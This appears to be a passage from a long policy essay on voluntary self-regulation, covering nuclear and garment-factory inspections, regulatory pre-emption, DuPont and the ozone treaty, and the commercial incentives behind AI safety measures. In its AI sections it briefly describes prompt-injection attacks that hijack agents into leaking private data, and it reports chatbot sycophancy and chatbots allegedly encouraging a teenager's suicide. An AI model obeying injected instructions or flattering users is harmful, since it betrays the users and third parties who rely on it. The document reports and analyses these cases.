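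The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that can order a plant to shut down, backs up this system. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then took its criticisms to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top two executives soon left. A reader of Devanney's nuclear blog recalled in a comment that the institute got "a couple" of chief executives fired in its early years and threatened companies with the loss of their insurance. The comment gives no names or dates, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what happened at Peach Bottom.

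Each nuclear plant owner has a direct financial interest in the safety of other owners' plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, the owners of every US reactor must pay a "retrospective premium" if an accident exhausts the plant's own liability insurance. This premium can exceed $150 million per reactor for the worst accidents. The owners also share the cost of damaged plants through their insurer, NEIL, which aims to hold enough money to pay two maximum-size claims (NEIL, 2025). A serious accident anywhere could also lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or Congress to impose costly new rules on every plant.

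Sharing the cost would not by itself make anyone careful, as the earlier example of twenty companies showed. But it gives each owner a reason to inspect the others, and if the inspections lead to penalties, the owners can act more like a single company that bears all their combined losses. Even then, they don't bear all the harm, because the Price-Anderson Act caps what they must pay.

Most competitive industries lack several of these features. In 1979 the typical electric utility was a local monopoly, and state regulators set its prices. Engineers from another utility could tour its plant without learning anything that would help them take its customers, and it could usually pass the cost of safety on to those customers. Companies that compete on technology would hesitate to let rivals inspect their work, and competition law might limit what they could agree on. They also rarely insure each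 other or pay for each other's accidents. An explosion at one chemical company can hurt the reputation of the others, but they do not usually pay for the damage. However, many American reactors have sold their power in competitive markets since the late 1990s, and the institute has survived. Monopoly may therefore matter less than the regulator and the shared cost of accidents.

Nobody can say exactly how much the institute has improved safety. All US operators belong to it, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. The institute's ratings are confidential, which may make inspectors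 and staff more candid but prevents the public from checking the ratings.

The institute also works closely with its regulator. The two jointly prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety for review by other countries. Government inspection is becoming lighter in some areas. An NRC plan reduces the number of security inspection procedures from 11 to 6 and moves all emergency-preparedness inspections online, except for exercises. The agency can still close a plant, but it may have less information for deciding when to do so.

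### Factory audits before and after Rana Plaza

Clothing brands have inspected their suppliers' factories for decades. In an ordinary audit, a brand or the factory hires a firm to spend a day or two checking wages, working hours and basic safety against a code of conduct. The report usually stays private, and the brand decides what to do about it. Auditors had inspected two of the garment factories in Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, but the code they used did not cover the building's structure. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,134 workers, according to LSE.

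Unions and campaigners had already proposed a stricter system. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe*, two brands had signed a binding safety agreement by 2012, but it needed four to take effect. After the collapse, brands and unions used it as the basis for the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that negotiated the Accord, reports that 43 brands had signed when it came into force in May 2013. More than 200 eventually signed. Brands now stood to lose far more by ignoring the dangers in the factories, even though those dangers had not changed in those few weeks.

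According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*, the Accord requires brands to disclose which factories supply them. Engineers inspect each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord publishes their reports with a repair plan. If a factory has to close for repairs, the brand and the factory owner are responsible for compensating its workers. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provides a neutral chair.

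The greatest difference from an ordinary audit is that unions can take legal action against a brand that breaks its commitments. In 2018 one brand settled a union claim by agreeing to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers' factories.

The Ethical Trading Initiative reported that by June 2015 inspectors had visited 1,500 factories and found 54,432 problems, about 36 per factory. Many of these factories had presumably already passed buyers' audits. The count doesn't show how many problems were fixed, but Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* found wide agreement that workers in the monitored factories had become safer. It also found that they still earned low wages and were afraid to report problems.

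It is less clear how much of the improvement came from making the agreement legally binding. A second group of brands, mostly North American, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Unions had no comparable power to enforce it, but according to LSE's account, both schemes had independent inspections and robust enforcement of repairs. Public attention was also intense, and brands in either scheme knew another collapse would be a disaster for them. A binding contract may matter most later, when attention has faded and repairs still cost money.

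In preliminary results, Ahsan and Iqbal (2025) found that safety compliance led factories to do less to improve product quality and to adopt more cost-saving and monitoring technology. This was a loss for the owners, but it also suggests that the compliance was more than paperwork, since filling in forms probably wouldn't have changed how they invested.

### Signs that compliance is real

Someone who can't visit a company's plants can still look for four signs of real compliance: measured outcomes, an auditor the company does not control, a penalty that has been imposed before, and limits on rewriting the standard. The table compares the schemes in this section on these four signs.

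| Scheme | What it measures | Who controls the checks | Penalty used | Who can change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Challenge | Emissions, as companies report them | No independent auditor | None | Each company sets its own target |
| Gujarat, usual audits | Pollution, often falsely | The plant | Seldom because of an audit | The government |
| Gujarat, new audits | Pollution, with re-checks | The researchers | Closure, loss of electricity | The government |
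| INPO | How staff and managers run the plant | The institute | Removal of executives | The industry |
| Bangladesh Accord | Hazards and repairs | Brands and unions together | Payment to settle a claim | Brands and unions together |

A company can satisfy a rule that asks for a policy by writing one. A rule about the harm itself is harder to satisfy on paper, although companies and auditors can invent the numbers. Invented numbers sometimes form a suspicious pattern. In Gujarat, auditors' particulate readings bunched just below the limit, while the true readings were widely scattered. Bunching is a good reason to repeat some measurements, but it doesn't prove fraud, because a plant might aim to stay barely legal.

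Of the four signs, the one about the auditor has the best evidence, which comes from the Gujarat experiment. The experiment also shows that it isn't enough to know that an auditor is a "third party". An outsider needs to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone repeated the work. Outsiders should ask the same about auditors for AI companies.

In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to lose their electricity, which suggests that the threat of a penalty matters. By contrast, as of 2000 the US chemical association had never expelled a company. An unused penalty may mean that everyone complies, so it is a bad sign mainly when other evidence shows that some members don't.

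None of these studies tested limits on rewriting the standard, so the case for them rests on simple reasoning. A company that can lower its target whenever the target becomes expensive will never have to break it. Climate Challenge members met with the Department of Energy periodically to discuss adjusting their commitments. The Accord's brands can't weaken their obligations without the unions' consent, but that protection lasts only as long as the agreement. The original ran for five years, and brands and unions have since had to negotiate several successors. The current version, which International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* dates to November 2023, now covers more than 240 brands. Since 2020, factory owners have also had seats on the board of the body that runs the inspections.

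A company can also genuinely comply without any of these signs. The Climate Challenge had no independent auditor or penalties, yet its early joiners apparently cut their emissions, probably because politicians and regulators in their home states were already pressing them. The signs matter more for companies with bad records, which Short and Toffel found least likely to do what they promised.

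## Can a voluntary standard weaken the law or hurt competitors?

A company can keep every promise it makes and still leave the public worse off. Its promises may lead people to stop asking for a stricter law. The company may also hurt competitors by getting governments or large customers to require its standard when smaller companies can't afford to meet it.

### Doing just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary action can pre-empt a law. A company decides how much to clean up, and citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigns take money and time, so the company only has to clean up enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble. In the earlier model of a regulatory threat, the company instead bargains with a regulator.

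Suppose a law would make a company remove 60 tonnes of pollution from its factory, and each tonne removed is worth $100,000 to the residents nearby. The residents can run a campaign that costs $2 million and has a 50 percent chance of getting the law passed. If the company does nothing, the campaign is worth $3 million to them on average, so they will run it. But if the company first removes 20 tonnes voluntarily, the law would remove only 40 more. A 50 percent chance of that is worth $2 million, the same as the campaign costs, so the residents no longer gain on average by running it.

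The company has to remove more tonnes to prevent a cheap campaign than an expensive one. If each tonne costs it the same with or without a law, it will volunteer only when preventing the campaign takes less than 30 tonnes, the average amount it would have to remove if the residents campaigned.

| Cost of the campaign | Tonnes the company volunteers | Residents' average net gain if it could not volunteer | Residents' net gain when it can |
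|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0m | 0 (it risks the campaign) | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| $2.0m | 20 | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| $2.5m | 10 | $0.5m | $1.0m |
| $3.5m | 0 (nobody would campaign) | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, the average cut falls from 30 tonnes to 20, but the residents are $1 million better off because they don't pay for the campaign. Companies usually keep a competitor out of a market by making entry less rewarding. Maxwell and colleagues point out that pre-emption works differently. It makes the company's opponents better off even if they campaign anyway, because the residents keep the 20-tonne cut whether or not the law passes.

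This favorable result assumes that the residents would pay for the campaign themselves. If a national environmental group would have paid, the residents save nothing when the group drops the campaign, and they lose 10 tonnes of cuts on average. The result also assumes that the residents know what the company has done. If the company announces a cut of 20 tonnes but makes one of 5, residents who believe the announcement end up with $0.5 million, half of what they could have expected if the company had offered nothing.

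*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models boycotts and regulation together, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A company can also usually abandon a voluntary measure more easily than it can get a law repealed.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied actual releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation and found that companies cut their releases more when the threat increased. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies respond to people who might organise against them. It is weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any laws. Places with many conservationists may also have more demanding customers and stricter inspectors, which could help explain the cuts.

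### Do modest programmes lower support for a law?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether companies' voluntary programmes reduce demand for environmental regulation. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the three groups most likely to demand such rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation.

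The result for activists and officials is more worrying than the one for voters, because activists have more practice at spotting empty gestures and officials help write the rules. Most voters don't follow environmental policy closely, so it would not be surprising if reassuring news changed their minds.

Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effects when every company in an industry joined. Full membership is normally an advantage because it stops free riding, but it also gives the industry the most protection against a law, even if the programme requires very little.

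An experiment can show that a voluntary programme changes what people say they want, but in a real dispute opponents would also tell those people how little the programme does. The EPA exempted metal finishers from its wastewater rule, which looks like pre-emption, but nobody has shown that their voluntary programme was the reason. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* concludes from earlier research that crowding out the law can benefit society by saving costs, but that the benefits may be smaller than those of regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

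### A rule that costs its sponsor money

Some companies want a law, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a large company might favour a rule that raises its own costs. In the paper's model, one dominant company competes with a fringe of small ones, and it profits if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost.

Suppose that the large company sells 8 million units a year at $100 each and that its small rivals sell 2 million between them. A new testing rule adds $2 a unit to the large company's costs. It adds $5 to the small companies' costs, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the expense. If the large company keeps its output the same, the price rises by

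rivals' extra cost × rivals' response ÷ (rivals' response + buyers' response)

Rivals supply 400,000 fewer units for each dollar their margin falls, and buyers buy 100,000 fewer units for each dollar the price rises. The rivals' response is 0.8 of the combined 500,000, so the price rises by $5 × 0.8, or $4.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $104 |
| Large company's cost per unit | $80 | $82 |
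| Large company's sales | 8.0m | 8.0m |
| Large company's profit | $160m | $176m |
| Small companies' sales | 2.0m | 1.6m |

The rule costs the large company $16 million a year but raises its revenue by $32 million. Buyers lose about $39 million and the small companies about $2 million, so the net cost to society is about $25 million a year.

Salop and Scheffman count only the gains and losses of buyers and sellers, and by that measure a rule that raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive always does harm. But a safety rule may also protect other people. If this one prevents more than $25 million of harm a year, it is worth having, even though it hurts competitors. The large company would gain the same $16 million whether or not the rule prevented any harm, so outsiders can't treat its support as evidence that the rule works or that it is a trick.

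For a large company, raising rivals' costs is safer than a price war. It loses no money while it waits for rivals to fail, and it gains even if they all survive. The strategy doesn't always need a government. In the Pennington case, which concerned American coal mines, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs most for the smaller companies, which relied more on labour. A purely voluntary standard can't raise rivals' costs by itself, since they can ignore it. It starts to hurt them when legislators copy it or important customers insist on it.

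### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is the best-known example of a company supporting limits on its own product. It was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and spent the next decade arguing that it was too early to regulate.

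In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, DuPont changed its position. It said that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might need decades to do so. It therefore called for a worldwide limit under a United Nations agreement. It added that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

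Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to cut CFCs by half. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly. The treaty has halted 99 percent of world production of the chemicals it controls, and the ozone layer is on course to recover by the end of this century, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

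DuPont said it was following the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think DuPont had understood those effects since 1986. CFCs had become a poor business. American restrictions on aerosols had left factories with spare capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would not pay that much while cheap CFCs were legal, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes.

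This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory well. The rule would end one of DuPont's own products, but small producers would suffer more because they could not develop new ones. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and over $75 million more in 1988 and 1989, the largest research effort in the industry.

### How much did the substitutes matter?

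Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, argues that DuPont did not have substitutes ready. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he writes that DuPont and its competitors dropped their research around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded. In 1986 DuPont could only repeat what it had said in 1979. It had endorsed something like a freeze on emissions and protested loudly when the negotiators moved on to a 50 percent cut. The important breakthroughs began in early 1988. In Parson's account, the threat of regulation produced the technology, not the other way round.

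Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. James Maxwell was apparently one of the article's two authors. In a 1997 article, Maxwell and Briscoe claim only that DuPont had made "limited" progress and that European producers suspected a breakthrough.

Some people still think Parson goes too far. A contributor to the blog discussion *lost in ozone again* (2011) argues that the US Senate would never have approved the treaty unanimously if industry had known of no workable alternative. But this is a guess about how politicians would have acted, and Parson's evidence about the timing of the research is more direct.

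The two main accounts differ less than they seem to. DuPont could gain from a treaty without a finished product, as long as it had a better chance than its competitors of developing one. Parson's evidence counts against the claim that DuPont engineered the 50 percent cut, but it is consistent with the view that the company's research strength made limits easier to accept.

DuPont also had a reason for wanting a treaty that was unrelated to substitutes. When the United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, most of Europe did not, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result. By 1986 DuPont's allies in the industry thought strict American rules were coming again. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that the terms would not favour them. This is probably the best-supported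 commercial motive, because it is compatible with both accounts.

DuPont's interests only partly matched the public's. Commercial advantage helped get the first agreement signed, but the public gained more because regulators and customers went further than DuPont wanted. The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. It planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with HCFCs, which damage ozone, though less than CFCs do, and it warned Congress against restricting them. Congress restricted them anyway and taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a new DuPont solvent. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the old uses had moved to the kind of fluorinated chemicals DuPont had hoped to sell.

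### Federal law against state law

In American law, "pre-emption" also refers to a federal law overriding state laws. AI companies have sought both kinds at once. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership between AI developers and the federal government that would give participants relief from state AI rules. It argued that hundreds of separate state bills could slow American companies in their competition with China.

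In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump tried to discourage state laws by executive order. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly passing such laws six months after the order. The companies' voluntary measures had evidently not persuaded state legislators that laws were unnecessary.

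Congress could override state laws more securely. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). It would also write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

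The case for a single federal law is only partly self-serving. Fifty sets of rules would be hardest on small developers, who can't afford a large legal department, so a patchwork could also raise rivals' costs. The objection is to overriding state laws without an equally protective replacement. Campaigners who could have won in one state would then have to win in Washington, which is presumably harder and more expensive. In the factory example, raising the campaign's cost from $2 million to $2.5 million halved what the company had to volunteer.

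The November 2026 elections have made a federal law more likely, but not necessarily a strict one. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto and recommends light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

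Campaign spending affects the same calculation by changing the chance that a law passes. Leading the Future, a political group that favours one national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If spending like this lowered the chance of a law in the factory example from 50 to 40 percent, the company could stop the campaign for the law with 10 tonnes instead of 20. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more AI safeguards.

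### Licences and open-weight models

Critics say that companies asking for regulation are trying to raise their rivals' costs. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable AI systems. His stated reason was the risk of serious harm, but a licence would also have been easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a start-up. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. This reversal is hard to explain if licensing was a plan to shut out competitors, because OpenAI's competition was growing at the time. But OpenAI may have decided that licensing would hurt it more than help it.

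Anthropic has faced the same charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of spreading fear to capture regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a better answer than his point about customers, because the law can't directly raise costs for small rivals it exempts. It doesn't help a large competitor that has spent less on safety, though the law may be intended to make such a company spend more.

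Open-weight models are the harder case. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. A rule requiring developers to do those things would be easy to follow for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but could make open release impossible. Companies that sell access to closed models would therefore benefit. But people worry about open release because of this same loss of control, so there are both commercial and safety reasons to support the rule. Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open release, said in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it released openly as its models improved. It gave safety as the reason, and keeping a model closed also stops competitors from using it for free.

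## Which AI safety measures would a company adopt for profit alone?

An AI developer often has both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same decision, so outsiders struggle to tell which one motivated it. It is easier to work out who would bear the loss if the developer omitted a safety measure. The table sorts six kinds of harm by the private share, which is the fraction of the loss that falls on the developer. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ranking is a judgement based on who suffers and how the loss could reach the developer.

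| Harm | Who suffers most | How the loss reaches the developer | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, ignored instructions | Customers | Cancelled contracts | High |
| Attackers hijacking a customer's AI agent | Customers and their clients | Cancelled contracts, legal claims | High |
| Theft of a model's weights | The developer, then anyone the thief attacks | Lost sales | High for the lost sales, low for the attacks |
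| Flattery and emotional dependence | Users and people close to them | Lawsuits, bad publicity | Low until someone sues |
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Strangers | Stricter laws, bad publicity if someone traces the attack | Low |
| Risks that many developers create together | Everyone | Hardly at all | Close to zero |

### Training on human preferences

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two examples of its behaviour and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

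1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. This was partly safety research, because a machine with a badly specified goal may do things its designers never wanted.

Training language models on human feedback also made them much better products, so a company that cared only about money would have had strong reason to do it. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the model had to rely on a text it had been given, the models trained this way made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. For the largest model, the extra training took only about 2 percent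 of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Later that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way.

The benefit went mainly to the user. The trained models produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when users asked for respectful ones, but they were much more toxic than GPT-3 when users asked for toxic answers. A model that follows instructions well is safer for its user but can be more dangerous for someone the user wants to harass.

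### Safety scores that rise by themselves

If safety and quality overlap this much, a developer can easily present ordinary product improvement as safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, measured the overlap by combining each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checking how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including one that tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. On a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, however, more capable models were more dangerous.

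Users still benefit when a model's truthfulness score rises with its capability. But the developer would have produced that benefit anyway, so it deserves no more credit than a chemical company that phases out a solvent it already planned to stop using. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful.

Later evidence suggests that AI products do not automatically have all the safety that customers want. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads while it works, which is called prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people launched 1.8 million such attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, for example by getting an agent to reveal private data. Larger and more capable models were not much more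 resistant.

Developers therefore have to work on this problem separately, and have good commercial reasons to. A company won't give an agent access to its accounts if a stranger's email can empty them. Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, which at least shows it thought buyers cared.

The commercial case for guarding a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, is more mixed. A thief who copies them gets a free copy of a product that the developer spent heavily to build. But the developer has no direct commercial reason to consider the harm the thief then does to others. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in sales and the victims of later cyberattacks $8 billion, the developer would bear only a fifth of the total loss. Its share is smaller still if the thief is a foreign intelligence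 service that doesn't plan to sell anything. The developer's own loss also shrinks as newer models replace the stolen one, though the old model may remain dangerous. A company seeking only profit would probably protect its newest model well against competitors but do less to protect it against spies.

### Flattery

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers people like, and people like being told they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both human raters and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

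In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that users in these trials were also more likely to return to the chatbot daily.

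Later research suggests that the incentive to flatter users is general. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. The study measured what people said they would do, which is weaker evidence than months of real use. Still, some of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who never chose to use the chatbot.

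Training a model to be friendlier may make it less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users because of bad publicity. The flattery was absurd, and users could post screenshots of it. A milder version that nobody mocked might have stayed. Flattery can keep people using a consumer chatbot even when it harms them, which gives companies a reason to keep it. That incentive is probably weaker in sales to businesses, since a firm that uses an agent to check contracts loses money when the agent approves a bad one.

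### Lawsuits over chatbots and children

Courts can increase a developer's financial stake in safety by making it pay for harm. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including product-liability claims. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

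The companies then changed their products. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the California suit and launched them that September. It later added software that estimates a user's age and applies stricter settings to apparent minors. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families.

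Character.AI's ban removed part of what drew its young users, so it looks like substantive compliance if the age checks work. Parental controls demand less of the company, since they help only when parents set them up and teenagers agree to link their accounts. The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. California passed a law on such chatbots a month later.

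Legal pressure has since grown. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. CBS News reported the same month that the FTC had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, points out that the states' case rests on what OpenAI said about its product, not on how dangerous the product is. A company can respond to that kind of suit by making the product as safe as it said or, more cheaply, by saying less about safety. Saying less doesn't protect it from suits over the injury itself.

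### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been most willing to cover the harms at the top of the table. Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold policies, through a start-up called Armilla, to businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Insurers have become less willing to cover broader risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

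An executive at the insurance broker Aon told a newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one mistake by a developer. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one source put the figure lower. Anthropic had recently agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

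Anthropic warned in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." The warning appeared in its Form S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

A developer without insurance pays for ordinary accidents itself, so it has a strong reason to prevent them, but it can't pay more than it has. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. If that were all it could lose, its share of a $1 trillion disaster would be about 13 percent, low enough for the incentive to weaken sharply in the private-share model. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, which raises the share. But Anthropic has promised about $800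 billion for computing, and those suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

### Do business customers pay for safety?

If the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is right, we should expect business customers to pay for safety. The filing for a share offering is a good place to look for evidence, because a company that hides important risks from investors can be sued. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little in its filing about the risks to everyone else. But such filings are meant to cover risks to investors, and Anthropic's is useful here because it lists the ways the company thinks harm to others could also hurt its owners.

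Some of those risks come from being careful. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warned that its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

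Those limits mostly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, and the customer who objected wanted to do more with the product. This fits the table. Buyers have reason to pay for an agent that nobody can hijack, but little reason to pay for limits on their own use.

The dispute did not ruin the company. Mowshowitz reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. He still considers the result disappointing, and attributes it mostly to how Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's in practical use. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that the models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Customers may still pay a premium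 for safety, but the evidence that they reward capability is much clearer, and the two are hard to separate when the same company sells both.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

Companies have less commercial reason to prevent misuse by criminals, because the victims are strangers and the criminal may be a paying customer. Open-weight developers have even less to lose, because victims will rarely be able to trace an attack back to a downloaded model.

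Moonshot, a Beijing developer, nevertheless accepted a visible loss in performance. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and exercises, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, K3, solved 33.3 percent and a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent.

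Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3 was, and a criminal who wants a stronger open model can download DeepSeek's. The public benefits mainly because Moonshot did not raise the limit of what free models can do by another five points. This was also Moonshot's stated aim, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

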